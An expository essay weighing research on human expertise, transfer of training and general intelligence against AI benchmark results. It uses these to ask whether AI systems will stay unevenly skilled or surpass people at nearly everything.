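# Uneven superhuman competence: what research on human expertise predicts about AI

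## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems in late 2026 do some things better than any person and other things worse than almost everyone. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the organisers of the ARC Prize, a machine-reasoning contest, count the proof among the signs that AI can now work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. But ordinary people are still better with their hands and more reliable at making sense of an everyday scene such as a cluttered kitchen. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives dexterity and everyday vision as examples of what people do without effort and AI systems struggle to do.

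Human expertise is uneven. A chess grandmaster is far better than other people at chess but usually no better at tax law, and practice at one skill rarely improves a very different one. The question is whether AI systems will also be uneven, superhuman at some tasks and weak at others, or will surpass people at nearly everything. The answer matters for safety because a system that is superhuman at finding software flaws but poor at judging people needs different precautions from one that is superhuman at both.

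### Terms

A *domain* is a body of tasks that share knowledge and methods, such as chess, cardiology or contract law. A system is *superhuman* when it does better than the best human experts at a stated task under stated conditions, as a pocket calculator does at long division. The conditions can matter a lot. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, when it ran with software that carried its reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard software that the organisers use to compare companies' models.

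*Jaggedness* is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities when each is measured against human ability at the same task. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose 2023 study of management consultants using AI described a "jagged technological frontier". The frontier separates tasks that AI can do from tasks that it can't. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a worker may lie on opposite sides of it.

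Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also propose a way to put a number on it. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Each z is capped at some limit, say 3 in either direction, so that one extremely high score doesn't dominate the result. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the z-scores across all tasks. The worked example has two tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so z is 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, and z is −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, about 1.50. J is zero for any system that has the same z on every task, whether it beats people or trails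 them.

A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Psychologists call the human one g. They infer it from the positive manifold, the finding that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at mentally rotating shapes.

Transfer differs from correlation between skills because it concerns the effects of practice. In *near transfer*, practice at one task improves performance at a closely related task, as when a violinist picks up the viola quickly. In *far transfer*, the tasks are only loosely related, as would be the case if chess lessons raised a child's marks in mathematics. There is no sharp line between near and far transfer.

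Arguments about AI and transfer often refer to two kinds of training. *Pretraining* is the first stage in making a language model, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how the model receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word it knows. A training program then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the actual next word more probable. After enough training, the model gives "tea" a higher probability than "gravel" as the end of "she made a pot of". *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* comes later. The model attempts tasks and receives a reward when a program confirms the answer. For example, it might write code to sort a list, and the program would check whether the list comes out in order. Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied pretraining data may make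 a model's abilities more even, and that training against verifiable rewards may make them less even because it pushes towards specific goals. They offer both as guesses for others to test.

### Three questions that people run together

People discussing jaggedness tend to mix three questions. The first is whether an AI system's profile of abilities at a given moment is uneven compared with the human profile. The second is causal: whether training in one domain improves performance in another. The third is whether the weak areas stop being weak over time, for whatever reason.

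The Yale Review's essay covers all three in a single paragraph. It first notes that AI does very well on some problems and fails on similar ones, then cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who holds that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem has no easy fix. Sutskever may well be right about generalization, but a weak area can still improve if a developer can train on it directly.

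Suppose that three AI systems, Ash, Birch and Cedar, start the year with the same scores: 90 in mathematics, 60 in contract law and 30 at making sense of a cluttered room, where 100 is the level of the best people at each task. Ash's and Cedar's developers spend the year training them only on mathematics. Birch's developer trains it on each domain in turn, and each of its scores changes only while it is being trained in that domain.

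| System | Training during the year | Mathematics | Contract law | Cluttered room | Uneven at year's end? | Transfer between domains? | Weak areas filled in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Mathematics only | 150 | 60 | 30 | Yes, more than before | No | No |
| Birch | Each domain in turn | 130 | 125 | 120 | Barely | No | Yes |
| Cedar | Mathematics only | 170 | 140 | 110 | Yes, as much as before | Yes | Yes |

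Birch has no weak areas left, but it has shown no transfer, because its developer paid to improve each area separately. Cedar beats the best people at all three tasks, yet its profile is exactly as uneven as it was in January, with 60 points between its highest and lowest scores. A jagged profile therefore doesn't guarantee that people will keep an edge somewhere, because even its lowest points can be above the human level.

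Real scores are harder to interpret. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in mid-2026, the low result puzzled its staff, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one of the games. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning between moves and condense its record of earlier play, the model solved all six levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, dated 3 September, reports that a newer OpenAI model had reached 62.7% with the standard software. By early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%.

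On this one benchmark, a weak area filled in within months, which answers the question about time but leaves the question about transfer open. The gains might come from training on other things, from training on puzzle games, or from better surrounding software. In July, at least a good part of them came from the software.

The jaggedness index, J, can make a model look smoother as it improves, even if the gaps between its underlying abilities are growing, when one of the tests has a maximum score. To illustrate their method, Morris and colleagues calculate that J fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, because the visual puzzle score rose from 41% to 75% while the mathematics score rose only from 13.20 to 14.25. They interpret the fall as a smoother profile. But the mathematics test, AIME, has a maximum of 15, and a perfect score gives a z of only 2.50, so the mathematics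 score had almost no room left to rise.

### The human yardstick

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that people misjudge which tasks are hard. Human ancestors competed for hundreds of millions of years at finding food and escaping danger, so people inherit superb machinery for seeing and moving, which makes both feel easy. Longhand arithmetic is a recent skill. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated that people use tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second when they do it. If someone could rewire the same brain as ten billion small arithmetic circuits, it would calculate a million times faster than the early computers.

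Chess gives a similar result. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) puts the brain's power at about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million. If the two played about equally well, Kasparov was applying roughly a thirtieth of his brain's power to the game, and he was probably the best player who had ever lived. The estimate is rough, since Moravec scaled it up from an estimate for the retina, but it illustrates that the best human performance at a task may be poor by some other standard.

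Moravec pictured human competence as a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memory are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. Advancing computer power is a flood that slowly covers the land, and in 1998 Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. The heights represent human ability, so the landscape for another species would have different peaks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan regards Moravec's paradox as a statement about which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and thinks it has little power to predict which ones will turn out to be hard.

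Moravec's observation also helps explain why people's abilities look even to them. School exams, job descriptions and games are all scaled to what people can do. The z-score has the same scaling built in, because the average adult, measured against average adults, scores zero on every task and so has no jaggedness. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the concept is anthropocentric. They note that no single person is equally good at everything, so they compare models with groups of people, and a model with the same peaks and valleys as the group would count as smooth. On the scale in the table above, where 100 stands for the best people at each task, an ordinary adult might score 5 in mathematics, 5 in contract law and 95 at making sense of a cluttered room, which is a more jagged profile than Cedar's.

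The jaggedness figure also depends on which people the model is compared with. In the Gemini example, the mathematics baseline comes from expert contestants and the puzzle baseline from people in general. If the mathematics baseline came from ordinary adults instead, the model's mathematics score would be higher and the jaggedness figure would rise above 1.50.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are so many possible goals and environments, anyone who wants to rank minds on a single scale must first decide how to divide them into types and how much each type counts. Nothing in nature settles those choices, so one scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 and an equally plausible scheme might give it a very different score. People do well on the usual lists of intelligent abilities because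 people wrote them, and the lists leave out abilities such as sensing electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in the head. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore prefer to speak of "familiar" intelligence, which resembles the human kind, and "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman skills with failures that few people would make. Schwitzgebel had credited the idea to Chilson, then a doctoral student, in the blog post *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023). On their view, neither a bizarre mistake nor a high score on an IQ test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

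This seems right as an objection to ranking minds on a single scale. It has less force against the question of whether AI will surpass people at nearly everything, because comparing a system with people task by task requires no weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A system that beat the best people at every task would rank above them however the tasks were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is unlikely, but for a separate reason. They expect people to keep some strengths for as long as human brains and AI systems are built differently, a forecast that evidence can count for or against. Comparing AI with people also makes sense for safety, as Morris and colleagues point out, since many of the worries are about gaps between what a model can do and what people can do.

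### Three positions

One position is that AI will stay sharply uneven, as human experts are. Like Ash, it will be far above people in some domains and below them in others. A second is that AI will surpass people at nearly everything, as Cedar does, even if its lead is much larger in some domains than in others. The third is that AI can become as broad as Birch, but only if developers train it separately for each skill.

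## The case that AI will stay sharply uneven, as human experts are

The case that AI will end up like Ash draws on more than a century of experiments with people. These experiments suggest that a skill consists mostly of knowledge about one kind of task, and that most of this knowledge is useless for other kinds. If machine skill is similar, there is no particular reason to expect a system that is superhuman at mathematics to be good at contract law.

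### Practice and shared elements

Schools around 1900 claimed that their exercises strengthened pupils' general powers of attention and accuracy. The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested this claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). Five people practised marking every printed word that contained both an e and an s until they had clearly improved. Before and after the practice, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and every letter A on a sheet of 500 jumbled capitals.

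Much of the improvement did not carry over. In a related experiment, one person practised marking verbs for about 250 minutes and cut their time by 30%, from 617 seconds to 431. The same person became only about 4% faster at marking other parts of speech, and their errors on those rose from 15 to 50. Another person became 18% faster with verbs and 3% faster with other parts of speech.

Skill did transfer between some similar tasks. After practice with e and s, accuracy improved most on words containing s and p, or e and r, pairs that each share a letter with the practised one. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed such gains to elements the two tasks share, such as a letter to look for or a habit of moving the eyes across a column of a certain width. Psychologists call this the common-elements theory. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates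 it with calculus. Analytic geometry should help a student learn calculus because the two subjects overlap, but there is no clear reason why Latin sentence structure should.

Thorndike and Woodworth called their own experiments "rough" and warned against taking any individual's record too seriously. Their theory has held up better than their data. Under the theory, transfer depends on how much two tasks share, so it need not be small.

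### What chess masters remember

A few hours of marking words may be too little practice to strengthen anything general. Chess masters have practised for years, so they make a better test. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, perhaps fewer. But after looking at a position for five seconds, a master could replace nearly every piece from memory, which weaker players couldn't do.

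Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and then rebuilt it from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master had no advantage on these random positions, so the master's better memory was limited to arrangements that occur in chess.

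Chase and Simon's explanation relies on chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces that a player recognises as a unit, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Years of play leave a master with a large stock of them in long-term memory. When the master recognises a chunk, a label for it goes into short-term memory, which holds only a handful of items in anyone. Recognising and labelling a chunk takes about two seconds. To rebuild the position, the master uses each label to retrieve the whole group from long-term memory, at a few tenths of a second per piece. Five labels that each stand for four or five pieces are enough to restore 20 or more. A beginner knows few patterns and needs a label for every piece or two. A master needs nearly as many on a random board, which has few familiar groups.

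The timing with which the players placed pieces supports this account. When they rebuilt positions from memory, they put pieces down in quick bursts with longer pauses between them. Pieces within a burst tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour. Pieces on either side of a pause of more than two seconds were related in these ways little more often than expected by chance. The master's first burst in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.4 for the beginner. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three stock kinds: pawn chains, castled kings, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

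If short-term memory is equally small in everyone, the master should recall larger chunks than the beginner, but not more of them. Instead, the master recalled 7.7 chunks per middle-game position, and the beginner recalled 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or might fill gaps by working out where pieces ought to stand.

They also thought that the same patterns help a master play well, because recognising a pattern brings good moves to mind before any slow analysis begins. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, write that expert players know tens of thousands of chunks and point out that information this specific can hardly help in other fields.

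Stronger chess players recall even random boards slightly better than weaker players do, though textbooks often report that the advantage vanishes completely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had three players. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo chess rating scale, roughly the gap between a good club player and a master, recalled about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one.

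Chunking also predicts this small advantage. Randomly placed pieces sometimes form a familiar group, and a player who knows more groups will recognise more of them. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulation, the program's recall of random boards rose slowly as it learned more chunks from real games, even though its general memory had not improved.

### Analogies that people miss

Stored knowledge might still help in a distant domain if people noticed that an old solution fitted a new problem. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested this with a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that can't be operated on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

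Before they tried the puzzle, participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the explosives. The general divides the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive at the same time. Anyone who sees that the army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour can solve the puzzle.

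*Problem-Solving by Analogy*, a textbook chapter, reports that only about 10% of people solve the puzzle without help. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) summarises Gick and Holyoak's experiments, in which some participants read the story and received a hint to use it. With the hint, all of them solved the puzzle in the first experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in the second. Without it, only 3 out of 15 participants found the solution when the story was one of three they had to memorise, and perhaps only one of the solvers spotted the analogy unprompted. In the last experiment, also without a hint, between 35% and 43% succeeded. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the comparison and also found that the hint helped.

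So the main obstacle was noticing that the story was relevant. Most people who had just read it could use it once somebody pointed this out. Perhaps they had stored it as a story about armies, so a question about tumours didn't bring it to mind.

Applying an analogy can be hard too. Kilov describes a 1991 experiment in which students learned to solve a problem about garden plants by finding a least common multiple. They then tried problems with the same structure about band members and boxes of cookies. Even when the experimenters told them which numbers corresponded, only 50% to 68% succeeded.

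But in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, the fortress story probably helped some readers who had no hint, since their success rate of 35% is still well above 10%.

### Training trials

Experts do tend to score well on general tests. Sala and Gobet found that chess players scored half a standard deviation higher in overall cognitive ability than people who don't play. That might be because chess makes people cleverer, or because clever people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. To find out, researchers can train one group and compare it with a similar untrained group.

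There have been hundreds of such studies. Sala and colleagues combined them in a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of other meta-analyses. It covered 332 samples with 21,968 participants (Gobet and Sala, 2022, *Cognitive Training*). Some participants had practised working-memory exercises, which involve holding and updating items in the mind. Others had played video games, had music or chess lessons, or played games that combine mental tasks with physical exercise. Sala and colleagues tested whether these activities improved abilities such as reasoning and language.

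The average far-transfer effect before any correction was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. When Sala and colleagues counted only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the average was 0.00.

A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active control group does another demanding activity that its members also expect to benefit from. Suppose that children who take music lessons gain six points on a reasoning test over a term, and children who have no extra lessons gain four. Music seems to add two points. But if children who take drama lessons also gain six, the extra points can't be due to anything special about music. They might come from the excitement of a new activity, or from trying harder on the test because the lessons are supposed to help.

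Sala and Gobet's earlier analysis of studies with children and young adolescents shows how much the choice of control group matters. The figures are in standard deviations.

| Training | Skills tested | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Other cognitive and academic skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | Other cognitive and academic skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
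| Working memory | Other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The far-transfer effects nearly disappear when studies use active control groups. The near-transfer effect hardly changes, so people do get better at tasks that resemble the one they practised.

Publication bias, which arises because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, was a smaller problem. Gobet and Sala estimate that it added only 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations. After both corrections, the average effects for ten combinations of training and age group or ability ranged from −0.03 to 0.02. Because these results are so consistent, it is unlikely that one kind of training works well but is hidden by the failures of the others.

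In 2020 Jacky Au and colleagues compared results from the two kinds of control group and found no meaningful difference. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis included overlapping sets of studies and mixed near transfer with far transfer. The second objection is strong because the last row of the table shows that near-transfer results barely depend on the control group, so including them would hide a difference in the far-transfer results.

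The evidence is thinner for some activities, such as chess, where only three of the samples had an active control group. Gobet and Sala's claim that "Far-transfer effects do not exist" is slightly stronger than the data support, but any general benefit of these programmes must be very small.

Research on sport has found similar results. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (Fransen, 2024) reviews products such as stroboscopic glasses, which briefly block an athlete's view at intervals during practice. Athletes who train with them improve on tests of vision and timing, but studies have found no consistent improvement in how well they play ice hockey, badminton or football.

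### Experts in trouble on their own ground

Experts can also fail at tasks that look very close to their work, and Kilov has collected many examples. Expert radiologists, who spend their days searching images for small abnormalities, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases. Among surgeons who operate through small incisions with a camera, only previous experience with a simulator of that surgery predicted performance on it, not years of practice or the number of completed operations.

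The surgical result may be due more to flaws in the simulator than to limits in the surgeons' skill. Kilov also mentions a study in which simulator scores poorly predicted performance with real patients, so the simulator may have left out much of what surgeons are good at. The radiology result is easier to interpret because nobody designed the Waldo pictures to imitate X-rays.

Knowledge can even hinder an expert. Psychologists call the tendency to use a familiar method when a better one is available *Einstellung*. In the chess studies that Kilov describes, the first four puzzles all had the same kind of solution. The fifth looked similar but had a better solution of a different kind. Experts reused the familiar idea and missed the better one, which less experienced players found. But one of those studies, published by Merim Bilalić and colleagues in 2008, found that stronger experts were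 less prone to this effect.

A change of rules can have a similar effect, because experts retain stored patterns that are now wrong. When researchers changed the rules of bridge in arbitrary ways, the best players had the most trouble adapting. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one.

### The archipelago argument

Kilov, of the Australian National University, uses this evidence to reply to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), which distinguishes capability from intelligence. The paper defines capability as success at particular tasks, and intelligence as solving a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas, often by analogy. Its example is the inverse square law, by which the strength of an effect falls with the square of the distance from its source. Physicists use that one idea for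 gravity, electrostatics and sound.

A pocket calculator contains many efficient procedures, but it can't find an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose, so it is capable without being intelligent. Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as doing "more with less". They think gifted mathematicians, who are often rather bad at arithmetic, do this, while language models have so far done "more with more" by accumulating separate capabilities.

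They also stress how quickly people can learn from words. In one line of research, people and monkeys learned two sets of paired symbols by trial and error, and their brain activity came to reflect which set was in use. A person who hears an explanation can reach the same state in minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown this kind of reorganisation in a language model. Users routinely give models new rules in a sentence, and the models often follow them. But this doesn't change the models' weights, and their behaviour doesn't show what is happening inside them.

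Kilov agrees that the inverse square law is a case of real intelligence but thinks that such cases are rare. The argument has five steps:

1. People seldom solve a problem by carrying a general idea over from another domain.
2. Experts aren't much different. They rely on a large store of patterns that are specific to their domain, which is why they fail outside it and sometimes inside it.
3. Expert performance is nevertheless a clear example of intelligence.
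4. Intelligence therefore doesn't require doing more with less.
5. A machine with millions of specialised parts, each excellent at its own task, could therefore be generally intelligent.

Kilov calls such a machine an "archipelago of experts". One part might diagnose retinal diseases, another might plan deliveries, and a third might read legal documents. The parts would share no unifying principles.

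The first step relies on experiments such as Gick and Holyoak's. For the second, Kilov also explains why we should expect expertise to be narrow. The chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen could beat Kilov with any opening, but against an equal, few openings would be good enough. As a task becomes more demanding, fewer responses are adequate, and the knowledge behind them has to become more specialised. Kilov compares this to a corkscrew, which removes corks much better than a pocketknife does but is useless for nearly everything else.

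Experts often look more flexible than this suggests, but Kilov argues that they have met so many variations that a case which seems new to an observer is familiar to them. Scientific breakthroughs look even harder to explain, because great scientists seem to apply deep principles again and again. Kilov replies that much of this may be luck and persistence. Some research suggests that each piece of work has about the same chance of success, so people who produce more have more successes. A scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. If ten thousand people each toss a coin 20 times, about 200 will get at least 15 heads and look gifted. Kilov puts the number at about ten, so the correct figure strengthens the argument.

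But a theory about which ideas succeed explains little about where the ideas come from. A physicist might use analogies to produce a hundred ideas and still be unable to tell which will work. So the creativity research is consistent with people using the kind of thinking that Krakauer and colleagues admire.

The dispute is partly about the word "intelligence". Krakauer and colleagues could accept everything Kilov says about experts and answer that much of expertise is capability rather than intelligence. They expect many of AI's capabilities to exceed human ones, as calculators have exceeded human arithmetic for over a century. The more useful disagreement is about unfamiliar domains. A system that does more with less should cope with a new domain after a few examples or a short explanation, whereas a system made up of separate skills would need to develop a new one.

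Kilov's conclusion is also slightly weaker than the claim that AI will stay sharply uneven. An AI whose abilities form an archipelago could be superhuman in "countless domains", and if developers can add islands cheaply, few gaps may remain. The stronger claim requires that some important domains go without an island, perhaps because developers don't think them worth the cost or lack the data to train on them.

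### From people to machines

The inference from people to AI systems is the weakest part of the case, because none of the human trials resembled the training of a language model. Most lasted hours and trained one skill in people who, like the control groups, already had years of ordinary learning. A zero result for chess lessons, for example, means that the lessons add nothing to a child's reasoning beyond what school and daily life already provide. It doesn't show how much those years of learning contributed. Learning to read helps with almost every later school subject, as the common-elements theory would predict, but these trials tested nothing like it.

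More training might increase transfer somewhat. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults*, a meta-analysis, found that transfer depended on total training hours, although the effect on reasoning was very small. But short trials can't be the whole explanation for weak transfer, because radiologists practise for years and are still ordinary at finding Waldo.

The number of domains trained on may matter more than the number of hours. During pretraining, a language model learns from text about chess, cardiology, contract law and thousands of other subjects, and all of it adjusts the same set of weights. No experiment could train a person this way.

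Varied examples may make transfer easier. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) discuss the idea that people who study several examples may form a general rule, which they can apply to a new problem more successfully than any one of the examples. Someone who has read about converging soldiers and about another converging force can more easily see that convergence is what matters. A language model's training data might include hundreds of versions of the same idea from different fields. If the model stores what they have in common, far transfer could be much easier for it than for Gick and Holyoak's participants, who had usually read one relevant story.

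Noticing an analogy may also be easier for AI systems. Most people could use the fortress story once they had a hint, and it would be simple to instruct an AI system to look for parallels in other fields before it answers. It might not find the right ones, but forgetting to look needn't be the obstacle it is for people.

Human experts also have limited time to practice. Gobet and Simon cite an estimate that a high level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours, or ten years, of intense practice. At that rate, a 40-year career has room for four domains. This would make human experts uneven even if practice in one domain helped somewhat in others. An AI developer can train one system on many domains at once and copy the result. So human unevenness has at least two causes, weak transfer between domains and limited time to practice, and the second doesn't apply to AI.

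A defender of the first position can reply that the explanation for the human results doesn't depend on the learner being human. If high skill consists of stored patterns, a machine also needs separate patterns for each subject, because knowing where a castled king usually stands doesn't help a person or a machine read a contract. The corkscrew analogy also concerns the demands of tasks, so it would apply to any learner. On this view, pretraining on thousands of subjects produces thousands of stores of patterns, and the system only looks general because it has so many of them. Kilov says the same about human experts who seem flexible.

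There is some evidence that neural networks work like this. Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a small network that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which looked like a compact model of the game. A later study found that the representation might amount to a large "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules of thumb for particular situations.

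On the other side, Krakauer and colleagues mention evidence that networks trained on language can predict how some physical or mathematical systems will change over time, without further training for that task. That looks more like an ability that carries over to new tasks. It is hard to be sure, because outsiders usually don't know what was in a model's training data, and a task that seems new may closely resemble something in it.

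The reply makes the first position plausible for machines but doesn't fully support it. Stored patterns explain why training in one domain might not help in another. But while a person has limited time to learn new patterns, there is no obvious limit to how many an AI system could store.

If machine skill consists of stored patterns, AI systems should perform worse as tasks become less like their training data, even when people find those tasks no harder. They should also make *Einstellung* errors, applying a familiar solution when a small change in the problem has made it wrong. Further training in one domain should do little to improve their performance in distant ones, even if they have already learned from thousands of domains.

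## The case that AI will surpass people at nearly everything

People who expect AI to end up like Cedar can accept that chess lessons don't improve a child's mathematics. They think people also bring a general ability to every task, even one they have never practised, and that brain training doesn't change this ability. If developers can build machines with much more of it than any person has, those machines might surpass people at tasks that have almost nothing else in common.

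### What test scores have in common

The main evidence for a general ability is that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this pattern, called the positive manifold, in 1904. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies, including some by researchers who had claimed not to find a general factor. The test scores correlated positively in every study. Each study also contained a general component, g, that accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance, and sometimes more. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 40% to 60%. When the same people take two very different sets of tests, the two g factors correlate highly, so g isn't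 specific to one set of tests.

Intelligence scores are also related to how well people learn. Scores at about age 11 correlate with national exam results at 16, by as much as 0.8 in some studies. Deary and colleagues write that intelligence is one of the best predictors of how well someone learns a job, although that correlation is only moderate.

Extra ability seems to matter even among very able people. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala collected some of the evidence in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people for decades. In two groups from the top 1% of ability, 20% of those in the lowest quarter earned a doctorate, compared with 32% of those in the highest quarter and about 1% of the general population. In the same two groups, 3.8% of the lowest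 quarter and 7.5% of the highest had patents. In a group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level, 19% had patents.

In these figures, the benefits of ability show no sign of leveling off near the top of the human range. If they did level off there, a machine with more of the same ability might gain little from it. The figures don't prove that ability caused the success, because the highest scorers may also have had better teachers or more ambition. They are weaker evidence about breadth, because a mathematician with ten patents may still be bad at diagnosing heart disease.

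### How practice can fail to transfer while scores correlate

It may seem odd that skills correlate so widely when practice at one rarely improves another. A simple model shows how both can be true:

score = (loading × general ability) + practice in that domain

A test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on general ability, or g. Psychologists estimate it from the test's correlation with g. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* notes that tests with higher loadings generally predict school and work results better.

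Suppose Ines has a general ability of 100 and Tom has 60. They take a test of logic puzzles, with a loading of 0.8, and a test of contract law, with a loading of 0.5. At first, neither has practised for either test. Tom then practises logic puzzles for a year, which adds 40 points to his logic puzzle score.

| Person | General ability | Logic puzzles | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 100 | 80 | 50 |
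| Tom, before practice | 60 | 48 | 30 |
| Tom, after practice | 60 | 88 | 30 |

Before Tom practises puzzles, Ines scores higher than he does on both the puzzle test and the law test. Across many pairs of people like this, scores on the two tests would be positively correlated. After a year of practice, Tom has overtaken Ines at puzzles, but his law score is still 30, so the practice hasn't transferred to law. If something had raised his general ability by 20, his puzzle score would have risen by 16 and his law score by 10.

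The same model gives the size of the correlation. Put ability and test scores on scales with a standard deviation of 1, and assume that practice in one domain is unrelated to general ability and to practice in the other. General ability is then the only thing the two scores share, so their correlation is the product of the loadings:

r = a₁ × a₂

If g accounts for 40% of the variance in each test, each loading is the square root of 0.40, or about 0.63, and the correlation between the two tests is 0.40. A programme that improves only practice in the first domain would not change the second score, however high the correlation.

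In reality, able people probably also get more from each hour of practice. If 100 hours of practice in one domain raised Ines's score by 50 points and Tom's by 30, neither would improve in the other domain, but Ines would find it easier to become good at both. People who expect broadly superhuman AI have something closer to this in mind. If a machine learned far faster than people do, it could become superhuman in one domain after another, even if it needed separate training for each.

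The model is simplified. Its last term should include natural talent for particular tasks, as well as measurement error and luck on the day. *Specific cognitive abilities are highly heritable independent of general intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) describes a meta-analysis which found that specific abilities such as reading and mathematics are as heritable as general intelligence.

The first term has a more serious problem. Conway and colleagues argue that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, and that g isn't a single ability. Suppose there are three unrelated processes: holding things in mind, ignoring distractions and switching between tasks. One test needs the first two, another the last two, and a third the first and last. If each process counts equally, any two tests correlate at 0.5 because they share one of their two processes. A statistician would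 find a general factor that accounts for half the variance in scores, even though no process contributes to all three tests. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says this kind of explanation is "not easily dismissed".

If this is correct, developers can't just give a machine more g. They could give it an excellent memory but leave it easily distracted, and it would then fail at tasks that need both memory and attention. But improving a widely shared process would still raise performance on many tasks at once. For forecasting AI, that might be nearly as good as a single general ability.

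Another difficulty is that g describes differences between people, who all have roughly the same kind of brain. Cars with more powerful engines tend to be faster both uphill and on the flat, but a more powerful engine doesn't enable a car to fly. Similarly, people's scores could rise and fall together even if all human minds were unsuited to whole classes of task. The positive manifold therefore doesn't show that a machine far above people in one domain must be above them in the rest.

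### Forecasters without a speciality

Clever outsiders seem able to beat specialists at forecasting, which suggests that expertise is not strictly specific to a domain. In the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead, participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch or a Greek exit from the EU. Sotala reports that the best of them, called superforecasters, had no particular expertise on most of the questions.

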